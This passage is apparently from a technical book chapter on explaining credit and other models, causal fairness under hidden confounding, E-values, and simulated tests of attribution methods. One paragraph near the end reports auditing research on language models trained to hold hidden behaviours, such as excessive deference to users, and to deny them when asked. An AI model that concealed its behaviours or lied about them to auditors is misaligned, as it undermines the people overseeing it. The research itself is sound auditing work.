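Even the conditional version is true only to the recorded data. In the loan example, both versions give +10.5 in every world. The gene experiment worked because all 40 causes were among the recorded features and the simulated outcomes contained no systematic errors, but a bank cannot be sure that either condition holds for its own data.

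*ConfoundingSHAP* redesigns the calculation to measure confounding. It defines v(S) as the negative of the bias that remains in an estimated treatment effect after adjusting only for the factors in S, and divides the total bias among the recorded factors. But it measures bias relative to an estimate that adjusts for every recorded factor, so by definition no bias remains once S contains them all. In World A, the method would attribute no bias to unstable income, because the data have no column for it.

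### Splitting a gap between groups by its causes

Instead of dividing a prediction among features, an analyst can divide the gap between two groups according to how it arose. This requires a causal model. Plečko and Bareinboim sort the recorded variables into the group X, background factors Z that the group does not influence, mediators W that it may influence, and the outcome Y. They call this arrangement the standard fairness model. If the groups are 0 and 1, the gap is the average outcome in group 1 minus the average in group 0, and it is the sum of three parts:

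Direct: E[ Y(1, W₀) | X = 0 ] − E[ Y(0) | X = 0 ]

Indirect: E[ Y(1) | X = 0 ] − E[ Y(1, W₀) | X = 0 ]

Spurious: E[ Y(1) | X = 1 ] − E[ Y(1) | X = 0 ]

Y(1) is the outcome a person would have in group 1. Y(1, W₀) is the outcome they would have in group 1 if their mediators stayed as they would be in group 0. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives these definitions, and the signs here are arranged so that the parts add up. The direct part is the effect of moving people from group 0 to group 1 while keeping their mediators the same. The indirect part is the further effect of letting their mediators change. The spurious part is the difference that would remain if everyone were in group 1, and it comes from background factors.

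Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with a simplified version of a famous case at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women. In their version, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments. Science departments admit 80% of applicants, arts and humanities departments admit 10%, and neither considers gender. The university therefore admits 59% of men and 45% of women, and the whole gap is indirect. They then imagine plaintiffs who claim that the university ignores the department and favours men by 14 points, which would make the whole gap direct.

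The distinction between the direct and indirect parts of the gap matters in law. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct part with disparate treatment, the American doctrine that forbids using a protected trait in a decision. Disparate impact covers neutral-looking practices with unequal results, and such practices may be lawful if the business has a good reason for them. Training a model to have no gap does not remove the need to distinguish the parts, because a direct disadvantage can cancel an indirect advantage. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that a zero gap is almost never enough to make the separate effects acceptable.

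The Berkeley records include the department, so an analyst can decide between the two stories by comparing men and women who applied to the same department. At the bank, if night-time card use plays the role of the group, the 17.5-point gap is entirely spurious in World A and entirely direct in World C, but an analyst with only the bank's records could not tell the two apart. If they assumed that nothing was missing, they would report a direct effect in both cases.

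Wrong records cause a different problem. In World B, night-time purchases prompt the reviews that lead to the mistaken entries, so they have a direct effect of 17.5 points on *recorded* default. Even a perfect decomposition of the bank's recorded defaults would give the same result in World B and World C.

The standard fairness model assumes that no hidden factor links any of the group, the background factors, the mediators and the outcome, and published decompositions depend on this assumption. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) analyses Adult, a widely used dataset of American census records in which women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. Under its causal assumptions, it attributes about 16 of those points to a direct effect of gender. "Direct" means only that the effect does not pass through a recorded mediator.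 If women lose income because of career breaks, and the data don't record career breaks, that loss will count as direct.

### Counterfactual fairness and its critics

A related idea applies to individuals. A predictor is counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same prediction as a member of another group. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, write the condition as

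P( Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a )

where A is the group, X is everything else on record, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received in group a′. Unlike an input swap, the counterfactual also changes whatever the group influences. If the bank imagines a 22-year-old applicant as a 40-year-old, it must also imagine the longer credit history and larger savings that the applicant would probably have by then.

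Both the direct effect and counterfactual fairness assume that a person's group could change while something else about them stayed the same. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) deny that this makes sense for sex or race. A causal diagram of the Berkeley case treats sex as a separate trait that influences which department a person chooses. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. On their view, if a society steers women towards the humanities, being steered that way is part of what being a woman means there. An analyst who imagines women as men but keeps their choice of department fixed has then changed only part of their sex.

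Their technical objection is to modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one link in a causal diagram and leave the others as they were. This is reasonable for causal links but fails if the links are partly definitions, because changing one then changes what the others are about. They also argue on moral grounds that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the social meaning of sex, so a method that isolates sex from this meaning may not be measuring discrimination at all.

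One reply is that an audit of a computer program only needs to change the sex recorded in a file, not anyone's actual sex. This follows from the distinction Janzing and colleagues draw between real characteristics and inputs, and it means we can still meaningfully ask whether a model responds to a recorded group. The reply is less helpful when the input is a photograph or an essay, because someone then has to decide which details to change, and that means deciding what makes someone a member of the group.

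Defenders of causal models can similarly study the effect of *perceived* sex on human decisions. An admissions officer could judge the same file under a man's name and a woman's name, and nobody has to suppose that the applicant became someone else. The law relies on some comparison of this kind. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a legal test of whether a similarly situated person outside the protected class would have had the same outcome. A defender could also break race or sex into parts that can change separately, such as neighbourhood or schooling. The results would then describe the effects of neighbourhoods and schools, and a critic could fairly ask whether they add up to the effect of race.

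The objection seems strongest against attempts to split a social gap into exact percentages due to race or sex. It is weak against the figures in the loan example, because people can change when they use their cards. Age is somewhere in between, because a bank can type "40" in place of "22", but no 22-year-old could have a 20-year credit history.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

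An analyst who cannot rule out a hidden confounder can still use sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong it would have to be to account for the pattern. Kilbertus and colleagues trace this method back to Jerome Cornfield's work on whether smoking causes lung cancer. The analyst assumes a hidden factor of a certain strength, recalculates the effect, and repeats this with stronger factors until the effect disappears. An expert then judges whether a factor that strong is plausible.

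The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, condenses this into one number. It starts from the risk ratio, which in the loan example is 32.5% / 15% = 2.17. Suppose that a hidden factor is *a* times as common among night-time users as among others, and that it multiplies the risk of default by *b*. If card use has no effect of its own, the largest risk ratio this factor can produce is

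ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the strength at which the factor could just explain the observed ratio if *a* and *b* were equal. Setting both to E and solving gives

E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) ) = 2.17 + √( 2.17 × 1.17 ) ≈ 3.76

So a confounder that was 3.76 times as common among night-time users and multiplied the risk of default by 3.76 could explain the whole pattern. A confounder weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other. If it only tripled the risk of default, it would have to be 5.2 times as common among night-time users. If it only doubled the risk, it could never produce a ratio of 2.17, however much more common it was among night-time users.

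The unstable incomes of World A are strong enough to produce the ratio of 2.17. They affect 75% of night-time users and 16.7% of the others, so *a* is 4.5. They raise the risk of default from 10% to 40%, so *b* is 4. The largest ratio they could produce is 4.5 × 4 / 7.5 = 2.4, which would occur if they affected all the night-time users and 22% of the others.

The E-value can make a hidden confounder more or less believable. If the strongest factor on the bank's records, such as existing debt, were only twice as common among night-time users and only doubled the risk, an unrecorded factor of nearly twice that strength would need some justification. Random variation weakens this conclusion, because with 1,000 applicants the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio extends down to about 1.71, for which the E-value is only 2.8.

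But the E-value depends only on the recorded risk ratio, so it is 3.76 in every world. The hidden confounder it describes does not exist in World B or World C, and in World B a high E-value could give the bank false confidence that night-time spending is dangerous.

### Fairness measures when something is missing

Researchers have extended the same reasoning to causal measures of fairness. Kilbertus and colleagues tested a counterfactually fair predictor of American law students' first-year grades. They assumed a causal diagram in which race influences earlier grades, and both influence admission test scores. For each student, they subtracted the grades and scores expected from these influences and gave the predictor only the remainders. If the diagram is right, the remainders do not depend on race, so the predictor is fair.

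They then assumed that some hidden factor made a student's leftover grade and leftover score rise or fall together, with a correlation *p*. They could not estimate *p* from the data, so they tried a range of values. For each value, they refitted the causal model, calculated what each student's grades and scores would have been if the student had been of a different race, and gave these to the original predictor. They measured unfairness as the average squared change in its predictions.

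Unfairness rose quickly as *p* moved away from zero, then grew slowly over most of the range. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones did. At every level of confounding, unfairness stayed below that of ordinary predictors, whether or not they used race as an input. A survey of British health service staff, with three confounded variables, gave a similar result.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use an imperfect causal model, but the quantities being compared are not quite equivalent. Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness by how far their predictions were from those of the supposedly fair predictor. They also suspected that errors in their model had caused the initial jump.

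Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) show in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* that when hidden confounding is possible, the data determine only a range for each of the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The analyst sets a limit, at least 1, on how strong the confounding may be, and a higher limit gives wider ranges. In simulations with known effects, the ranges contained the true values as long as the limit was high enough, while estimates that ignored the confounding were wrong.

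They also trained models to keep the whole range close to zero. On one simulated dataset, the range for the direct effect ran from 0.06 to 0.14 for an ordinary model. A model trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden confounding still had a direct effect of 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and the model trained on the full range had 0.00 to 0.01.

When Schröder and colleagues applied the method to an American survey of prisoners, the ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones. Their robust model predicted similar sentences for both. They attribute the ordinary model's gap to historical bias. That may well be correct, but the survey cannot establish it because, as they note, the data lack facts such as the offenders' housing and family background.

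Sometimes a range is narrow enough to show the direction of an effect, though not its exact size. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calculated ranges for COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It found a positive spurious effect of being African-American and a negative direct effect of being old rather than young.

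Errors in the recorded outcomes need a separate analysis. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) calculated how far a fairness measure could move if a given share of those outcomes were wrong. They judged that, of 14 standard datasets, 69% used a doubtful proxy for the outcome of interest, 85% covered only part of the relevant population, and 85% contained outcomes that the organisation's own policies could have influenced. For example, a bank that charges some customers higher interest makes it harder for them to repay, and may then mistake the resulting defaults for a difference between groups.

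Small errors in the data can greatly change the measured gap between groups. Using the Adult data, Fawkes and colleagues trained a model to have equal error rates for different groups. They then allowed for up to 5% of the recorded outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing from the data. In the worst case, the gap in error rates could be the largest possible. Measures that compare only the groups' predictions were less sensitive to these errors because they do not use the recorded outcomes. The worst case may be very unlikely, and assumptions about the direction of the errors can considerably narrow the range of possible gaps. For reoffending, an analyst might assume that the police miss some crimes but that nobody is wrongly convicted. Fawkes and colleagues warn that such assumptions create a false sense of security when they are unrealistic.

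In World B, 7% of the 1,000 recorded outcomes are wrong, and all the errors concern night-time users. Before checking any files, the bank can calculate how many errors would explain its pattern. The fraud team would have had to enter 70 of the 130 night-time defaults by mistake, or staff would have had to miss 105 real defaults among the other 600 applicants. Unlike with an unrecorded confounder, the bank can check for such errors by comparing a random sample of the files with the customers' actual payments.

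## Simulations in which the cause of the pattern is known

In simulated bank records, a researcher can plant a cause, such as unstable incomes or wrong entries for one group, train a model on the data, and check whether an explanation method points to that cause. This is the only direct test of whether a method can tell the possible causes apart, because nobody can look up the true cause in real data. Even in the asthma case, the best available answer was what the doctors thought had probably happened.

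*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) makes a similar point about image models. A model may rely on shortcuts a person would not think of, so people generally cannot know in advance what a correct explanation of it would look like. *Explainable AI needs formalization* recommends artificial data that resemble real data but come from a known formula, which determines all or part of the correct explanation. Researchers have used such data to test many methods, including Chang and colleagues' search for subgroups with unusual attributions.

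A simulation can show how a method behaves when different causes produce different records, and whether the method finds patterns that nobody put in the data. It cannot solve the problem of the three worlds, because identical records still lead to identical explanations.

### Splitting a credit gap feature by feature

*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP software, simulates 10,000 borrowers, about half of them women. Each borrower has four hidden traits, each a random number between 0 and 1: income stability, income amount, spending restraint and consistency. The simulation multiplies the four together, and the 40% of borrowers with the lowest products default. The lender sees only four features that depend on these traits: job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Sex affects none of this, so apart from chance, any gap between men's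 and women's predicted risks must come from an error that the tutorial deliberately introduces.

Since the baseline is the same for everyone, it cancels out of a comparison between groups, and the gap splits exactly into one part per feature:

average prediction for women − average prediction for men = Σⱼ (average φⱼ for women − average φⱼ for men)

Here φⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j, and the predictions are log-odds of default. The tutorial computes this split in seven scenarios.

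| Scenario | What the tutorial changes | Gap in predicted risk | Where the split puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | None | Nowhere |
| B | Lowers women's reported incomes by random amounts up to 30,000 | Women look riskier | Reported income |
| C | Removes up to two late payments from women's records | Women look safer | Late payments |
| D | Records 30% of women as defaulting instead of 40% | None | Nowhere |
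| E | As D, plus a "brand X purchase score" that is correlated with sex | Women look safer | Brand X score |
| F | As E, plus shorter recorded job histories for women | None measurable | Job history and brand X score, in opposite directions |
| G | As F, plus sex as a feature | Larger than in F | Job history and sex |

The split correctly locates the misreported features in B and C. In F it finds both errors, although they cancel out in the total.

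It does worse when the error is in the outcome. In D, a quarter of women's defaults are missing from the records, but the four features carry no information about sex, so the model cannot lower its risk estimates for women alone. It lowers them for everyone, because the recorded default rate is about 35% and the true rate is 40%. In E, the model can use the brand X score as a proxy for sex, and the split attributes the gap to that score. An analyst who trusted the split would check the shopping data, but the brand X score is accurate and the error is in the default records.

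Scenario G applies the SHAP tutorial's remedy, which is to add sex as a feature. The part of the gap that was attributed to the brand X score moves to sex, while the part attributed to job history stays there. The tutorial interprets the part that moved as label bias and the part that stayed as an error in that feature.

This works only because the tutorial stipulates that men and women really default equally often. The code that hides a quarter of women's defaults sets their default rate to 30%. The same line could simulate a world in which only 30% of women defaulted, perhaps because of an unrecorded factor. The split would be the same, but the gap attributed to sex would be real.

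The tutorial acknowledges a similar problem with scenario B, where the split cannot show whether women's incomes are misreported or really lower. The code has a setting for a real income gap, but none of the seven scenarios uses it. The recorded defaults could help distinguish the two explanations. If the lender understates women's incomes, women will default less often than men with the same reported income, because they actually earn more. If women really earn less, women and men with the same reported income should default about equally often. This check assumes that defaults are correctly recorded and that men and women with equal incomes do not differ in some other hidden way.

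The simulation also leaves out the kind of pattern the bank found, in which the same behaviour counts differently in two groups. Its model adds up 500 decision trees, each with a single split on one feature, so a given job history or income contributes the same amount for a man as for a woman.

### When explanations fit one group worse than another

To find out why explanations are sometimes less accurate for one group, Mhasawade and colleagues (FAccT conference, June 2024) simulated a feature that works differently in two groups. They tested LIME, which makes 1,000 altered copies of a case, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. The explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which the linear model makes the same prediction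 as the model it is meant to explain.

They simulated 20,000 people in two equal groups, one labelled disadvantaged. Two features, L and C, affect a yes-or-no outcome, and both group membership and C affect L. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks, with and without the group as an input, and measured the difference in fidelity between the groups.

| Problem | How they simulated it | Largest gap in fidelity (percentage points) |
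|---|---|---|
| Small sample | The disadvantaged group's share of the training data fell from 50% to 5% | 1.6 |
| Covariate shift (unrepresentative training cases) | They removed disadvantaged people with low values of L from the training data | 4.5 |
| Concept shift (L affects the outcome differently in the two groups) | They changed the weight of L for the disadvantaged group only | 27.6 |
| Omitted variable | They withheld C from the model and varied its direct effect on the outcome | 1.6 |

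Concept shift comes closest to the bank's pattern. In the formula that determines the outcome, L has a weight of +0.5 for the advantaged group. For the disadvantaged group, its weight is +0.5 at the lowest setting, where the groups do not differ, −0.5 at the middle setting and −1.5 at the highest. At the highest setting, the gap in fidelity was 5.9 points for a neural network that had the group as an input and 27.6 points for one that did not. The second gap is probably larger because L and C together reveal a good deal about group membership. A network without the group label can infer the group from them, but the resulting rule bends too sharply for LIME's linear approximation. For logistic regression, which cannot learn such a rule, the gap stayed below 0.6 points.

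Omitting a variable mattered much less. Leaving C out of the neural network raised the gap from 0.13 to 0.27 points when C had a direct effect of 0.5 on the outcome, and from 0.09 to 1.55 points when the effect was 1.5. With logistic regression, the gap stayed below 0.1 points whether or not the model included C.

Hidden confounders could still be harmful despite these small numbers, because fidelity compares an explanation with a model, and a missing variable changes both together. In this simulation, C is also unrelated to group membership, so it confounds only the link between L and the outcome. Mhasawade and colleagues list the lack of confounding between group and outcome among their study's limitations.

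The study is useful here mainly as a warning about artifacts. If LIME fits a model badly for one group, the group's attributions may look unusual for that reason alone. Such differences in quality are common. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) found a statistically significant difference between genders in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of dataset, language model, explanation method, quality measure and random seed. In 54.8%, the difference was also considerable. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) used artificial text to show that attribution methods can favour certain words or positions. Different methods gave different patterns for the same model, so at least some of the patterns must have come from the methods.

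An explanation can be faithful to the model and still fail to expose bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) examined models that detect hate speech and found no clear link between how faithful an explanation method was and how well it revealed racial bias. Some methods scored higher on faithfulness than others but were consistently worse at finding the bias.

### Confounders that the method can see

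Some simulations include a confounder, but they usually give the method a column for it. *Causal SHAP* (2025) presents a version of SHAP that first infers a causal diagram from the data. In one test, on invented health records in which coffee drinking has no effect on lung cancer risk, Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of zero, while a standard version of SHAP did not. In a second dataset, body mass index is a confounder and the true effect of diet on cardiovascular risk is 0.55. Causal SHAP estimated 0.24, less than half the true effect, but two standard versions got the sign wrong, at −0.55 and −0.19.

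The paper counts such results as failures of ordinary SHAP to capture causality, but they may not be failures to explain the model. If a model uses coffee drinking as a proxy for some real cause of cancer, a method that explains the model accurately should give coffee some credit.

*ConfoundingSHAP*, which divides up the bias in an estimated treatment effect, has also passed tests of this kind. Its simulated records mix a confounder with variables that affect only the treatment, variables that affect only the outcome, and pure noise. The method attributed by far the largest share of the bias to the confounder and almost none to the other variables. Again, the confounder was recorded. These tests show that a method can pick a confounder out of a list of variables, which would help the bank if it had already collected data on shift work.

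Similar experiments can be done with images. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes artificial brain scans made by deforming an average brain in one place to represent a disease and in another to mark membership of a group. Random variation in overall shape makes each scan unique. One dataset had 1,000 diseased and 1,002 healthy subjects, and the researcher could set how often the group mark appeared in each. Other researchers have deliberately skewed real X-ray training data to create a similar link between group and disease. In both cases the researchers chose the link, so the only open question is what the model does with it.

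### Does the model use the link?

Answering that question requires comparing a model that uses the link with one that does not. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) does this with three numerical features, one of which is correlated with group membership. In one scenario, the outcome depends on all three features, so the model learns to use the correlated one. In the other, the outcome does not depend on that feature, so the model does not need it to predict the outcome. The groups differ in the same way in both scenarios, so an attribution method that flagged the feature both times would be describing the data rather than the model.

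Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) had earlier applied the same idea to photographs of faces in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*. They trained two classifiers to recognise smiling in pictures of celebrities. For the first, they selected training pictures in which the men smiled and the women did not, to make the classifier depend on gender. They trained the second on data without this bias.

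They then used three methods, including their own, DiVE, to generate counterfactual images. These are altered versions of a photograph that change the classifier's output, for example from "not smiling" to "smiling". If a classifier depends on gender, some of the alterations should make a woman look like a man. A separate classifier with perfect accuracy on gender labeled the altered images. The figures below are for images altered to change the classifier's output to "smiling".

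| | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE | Actual dependence on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier: altered images that show men | 52% | 94% | 89% | |
| Unbiased classifier: altered images that show men | 48% | 41% | 42% | |
| Biased classifier: alterations that changed the person's gender | 12% | 29% | 22% | 75% |
| Unbiased classifier: alterations that changed the person's gender | 7% | 13% | 10% | 4% |

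DiVE and xGEM+ clearly distinguished the two classifiers, while Progressive Exaggeration barely did in this direction. It did much better on alterations from "smiling" to "not smiling", where 82% of its images for the biased classifier showed women. But all three methods greatly understated how much the biased classifier depended on gender. When explaining the unbiased classifier, they also changed some people's gender more often than its behaviour warranted. An auditor without a comparable unbiased classifier would have had trouble interpreting DiVE's 22%.

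A recent counterpart, *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), trained two classifiers to separate faces in their twenties from faces in their fifties. One learned from data balanced by gender, and the other from data with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. The paper's system generates 50 pictures that a classifier confidently assigns to an age group, captions them, and has a language model write a report on the classifier's biases. People rated the reports on a five-point scale, with averages of 4.2 and 4.1 for the skewed classifier's two age groups and 3.9 for both of the balanced classifier's. The raters already knew how each set of training data was biased, so these scores do not show how often someone without that knowledge could have picked out the skewed classifier. The older experiment is more informative on this point.

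Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test, the largest recent one of this kind, in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. They built 130 image models that each depend on a known attribute, which in 60 of them is the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with a detector for the planted attribute, and lowers its score when the attribute is absent. For instance, one model recognises aprons more confidently when women wear them.

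An AI agent then investigates each model. It proposes an attribute that might matter, generates or edits pictures to test the idea, and describes what it finds. To check the description, it generates new pictures that should score high or low if the description is right. If the high and low scores are not far enough apart, it starts again, up to ten times. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour modestly better than those of agents that did not check themselves. When a language model judged which of two descriptions was closer to the truth, it chose this agent's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

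The agent did worse on models with unusual dependences, such as an apron detector that favours men. Li and colleagues suspect that prior expectations in the agent's language model influence the search. The agent found both attributes in 80% of cases when a model required them together, but in only 20% when a model responded to either one. It probably stops looking after it finds one satisfactory answer. An auditor at the bank could similarly find that a model penalises young applicants and miss that it also penalises renters.

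*Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (2025) used synthetic models instead of text descriptions or generated pictures. It planted bias against women in one model and against Black women in another. Its method was right about the first model 90% to 95% of the time, depending on the settings.

### What a planted cause can and cannot vouch for

A model may not learn a cause that has been planted in the data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises several existing tests for defining the correct explanation from the data alone.

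In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. They then trained BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, to tell the versions apart. Only the gendered words differ, so in "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat" the correct attribution goes to "she" and "her". Attributions improved when the researchers retrained more of BERT, especially the layers that turn words into numbers. They trace the remaining errors to gender associations from BERT's original training. But if BERT still links cats with women, an attribution to "cat" correctly describes the model, even though that word is the same in every version of the sentence.

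In experiments on hidden behaviours in language models, too, training a model to have a behaviour does not guarantee that the model will show it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have one of 14 behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and to deny it when asked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) later checked whether 13 of these models showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven met both conditions. A detection rate therefore depends on whether the training worked, as well as on the detection method. It also depends on the type of training. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, auditors had more success with models trained on documents about the behaviour than with models trained on examples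 of it.

The planted causes are also much simpler than real ones. The credit simulation has four features and at most two errors at a time, and its author knows where the errors are. Real confounders may be numerous, weak and hard to separate, and analysts don't know in advance what they are. Even the direction of an effect may differ between simulated and real data. In Mhasawade and colleagues' simulation, leaving out C widened the neural network's gap in fidelity, but when they left nationality out of a network trained on the Adult census data, the gap narrowed from 8.3 to 7.0 points. Leaving out the group label under concept shift also had opposite effects in the two settings. Showing that a method can work in simulation therefore doesn't establish that it has worked on a particular set of real records.

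The bank could make the simulation more like its real data by keeping its real applicants and simulating only whether they default. It would assign young and old night-time card users the same default risk, retrain the model, and recompute the attributions. If night-time card use still counted more heavily against young applicants, the method or the fitting software would be a likely source of the original pattern. If the pattern disappeared, that explanation would become less likely.

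## Searching data for groups with unusual explanations

In the examples so far, the analyst already knew which group to look at. The bank noticed its young night-time card users because someone compared two age groups, but it might never have thought to check divorced women over 60. Chang and colleagues wrote a program that searches for groups with unusual explanations. In their main example, which concerns criminal defendants in Florida, an analyst still has a lot of work to do after the search.

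### Measuring the disparity

Feature importance disparity, or FID, is the absolute difference between a feature's importance inside a group and its importance in the whole dataset. The definition allows any measure of importance. For attributions, Chang and colleagues use an average version:

AVG-FID(j, g) = | (1/|g|) Σ g(x) φⱼ(x) − (1/n) Σ φⱼ(x) |

Here φⱼ(x) is the attribution of feature j for person x, n is the number of people, and both sums run over the whole dataset. The function g(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. It can also be a fraction so that, for example, a person of mixed race counts half towards each of two groups. The group's size, |g|, is the sum of g(x) over the dataset.

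A large AVG-FID can arise even when the model applies the same rule to everyone, because average attributions can still differ between groups. Suppose a bank's model adds 10 percentage points to the predicted risk of anyone who uses a card at night, whatever their age. A quarter of applicants are under 25, and 60% of them use their cards at night, compared with 20% of older applicants. Overall, 30% of applicants use their cards at night, so the SHAP value of night-time use is +7 points for them and −3 points for everyone else. The average is zero over all applicants and 3 points over those under 25 (0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 3), so the AVG-FID is 3 points.

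A feature is most likely to have an unusual attribution in a group when it also helps to define that group. When Chang and colleagues searched the Florida data for groups with unusual attributions for age, the top group consisted mainly of young people who were not Asian. Because the program had chosen this group partly by age, its attribution for age was bound to be unusual.

### A game between two players

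An analyst could compute the AVG-FID of every group if there were only a few. But a pattern may appear only in a combination of traits, such as divorced men under 30. If a dataset records 16 yes-or-no traits, and a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each one, there are 3¹⁶ possible groups, or about 43 million.

Chang and colleagues allow even more kinds of groups. Their program gives each sensitive trait (such as race, sex or age) a weight, adds up the weights for each person, and puts everyone with a total above a threshold in the group. This lets the program use age as a number instead of a set of bands. They prove that the search problem in its most general form is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

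Their program treats the search as a game. One player picks the group. The other sets charges and subsidies to keep the group within a chosen size, such as 5% to 10% of the data. Without a limit on size, the program could reach a high average by picking a few extreme people. Fixing the size also makes the problem easier, because the group with the largest total attribution is then also the group with the largest average. For each feature, the game runs as follows:

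1. The program computes the feature's attribution for every person.
2. The group player gives each person a score, which is the attribution minus any charge for membership or plus any subsidy. It fits a linear regression that predicts these scores from the sensitive traits, and puts everyone with a positive predicted score in the group.
3. The other player raises the charge if the group is too large, or the subsidy if it is too small.
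4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither could gain much by changing strategy.
5. From all the rounds, the program keeps the group of the right size with the largest disparity.

It plays the game twice for each feature, once to find unusually high attributions and once to find unusually low ones. This usually took 3,000 rounds or fewer.

Chang and colleagues prove that the groups come close to the best possible on average if the group player always makes the best available choice. Linear regression only approximates that choice. The proof also covers the average over all rounds, while the program keeps a single group. So the evidence that the search works in practice has to come from experiments.

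### What the searches found

They ran the search on four datasets with four measures of importance: SHAP, LIME, the gradient, and linear regression coefficients. The gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as a feature changes. It takes so long to compute that they used it only for the Florida data. For the last measure, they fitted a linear regression inside the group and compared its coefficients with those for the whole dataset. The table shows the feature with the largest disparity under SHAP and under LIME.

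| What the model predicts | People | Top feature with SHAP | Its average overall | Its average in the group | Top feature with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades | 395 | Absences | −0.15 | −2.1 | Failures |
| Whether Florida defendants reoffend within two years | 6,172 | Age | 0.012 | 0.41 | Age |
| The same defendants' COMPAS risk scores | 6,172 | Age | 0.06 | 2.35 | Age |
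| Whether people open a bank account after a marketing call | 30,488 | Euribor interest rate | −0.004 | 0.016 | Number of employees |
| Whether Michigan residents earn over $50,000 | 50,008 | Education | 0.023 | 0.15 | Age |

Chang and colleagues report that, according to LIME, age was on average 225 times more important for one group in Michigan than for the whole population. Ratios like this are less informative than the absolute difference between the two averages, because positive and negative attributions cancel out in the overall average and leave it close to zero. Almost any group's average will then be a large multiple of it.

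The disparities in the table were measured on people left out of the program's search, a fifth of each dataset (half for the pupils). With SHAP, LIME and the gradient, disparities were about as large for these people as for those used in the search, so the program had not just found chance patterns in one sample. The linear regression coefficients were less stable.

To check for false discoveries, Chang and colleagues simulated 4,000 people whose outcome was the sum of three features and some noise, with no connection to age, sex or race. The largest disparity was 0.13. They then multiplied the weight of one feature by 50 for older Hispanic people only, about 13% of the population. The disparity for that feature rose to 1.78. The disparities for being Hispanic (27.1) and for age (10.6) were larger, and the next largest after these three was 0.03. The group the program found for the top feature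 contained 64% of the older Hispanic people.

The search therefore found roughly the right people, but the feature whose weight had changed ranked only third. That feature was always close to 100, so multiplying its weight by 50 added about 4,900 to the outcome of everyone in the group, and the model could account for most of that increase using Hispanic ethnicity and older age. An analyst who looked only at the top result might conclude that ethnicity itself mattered.

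In about half of the real cases, groups defined by several traits had larger disparities than any group defined by one trait. In the Florida data, for example, the gradient for having been arrested without charge was about a quarter as large in one multi-trait group as in the whole dataset, and no single-trait group differed nearly as much. In the other cases, the two kinds of group had about equally large disparities.

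The model did not consistently make the most mistakes on the groups with the most unusual explanations. When the model predicted reoffending, the false positive rate was 40 points above average in the top group for SHAP and 7 points below average in the top group for LIME. Chang and colleagues also used an existing program to find the groups with the most unusual false positive rates. In the Florida data, the largest SHAP disparity in any of those groups was 0.06, compared with 0.4 in the group from their own search.

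### A group of defendants in Florida

The news organisation ProPublica published the Florida records, which come from Broward County, in 2016 as part of an investigation of COMPAS, the risk score mentioned earlier. Chang and colleagues used them to train their own model of reoffending, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Using SHAP, they found a group for which the number of prior offences counted for substantially more than it did for defendants in general. The group makes up about 9% of the training data, and they describe it as largely defined by Native American and African American males.

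The model's accuracy was about one percentage point lower for this group than for the whole population, and its false positive rate was about one point higher. A separate model for the group lowered the false positive rate by 7.5%, raised accuracy by 7%, and more than halved the disparity in attributions. Removing prior offences from the features reduced the gaps moderately but made the model noticeably less accurate.

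The description of the group is misleading. ProPublica's breakdown of the same 6,172 defendants lists only 11 Native Americans, so they make up at most 2% of a group of about 555. They appear in the description because the program gave being Native American one of the largest weights. Linear regression estimates the weight of a rare trait from very few people, so the weight can easily be large by chance.

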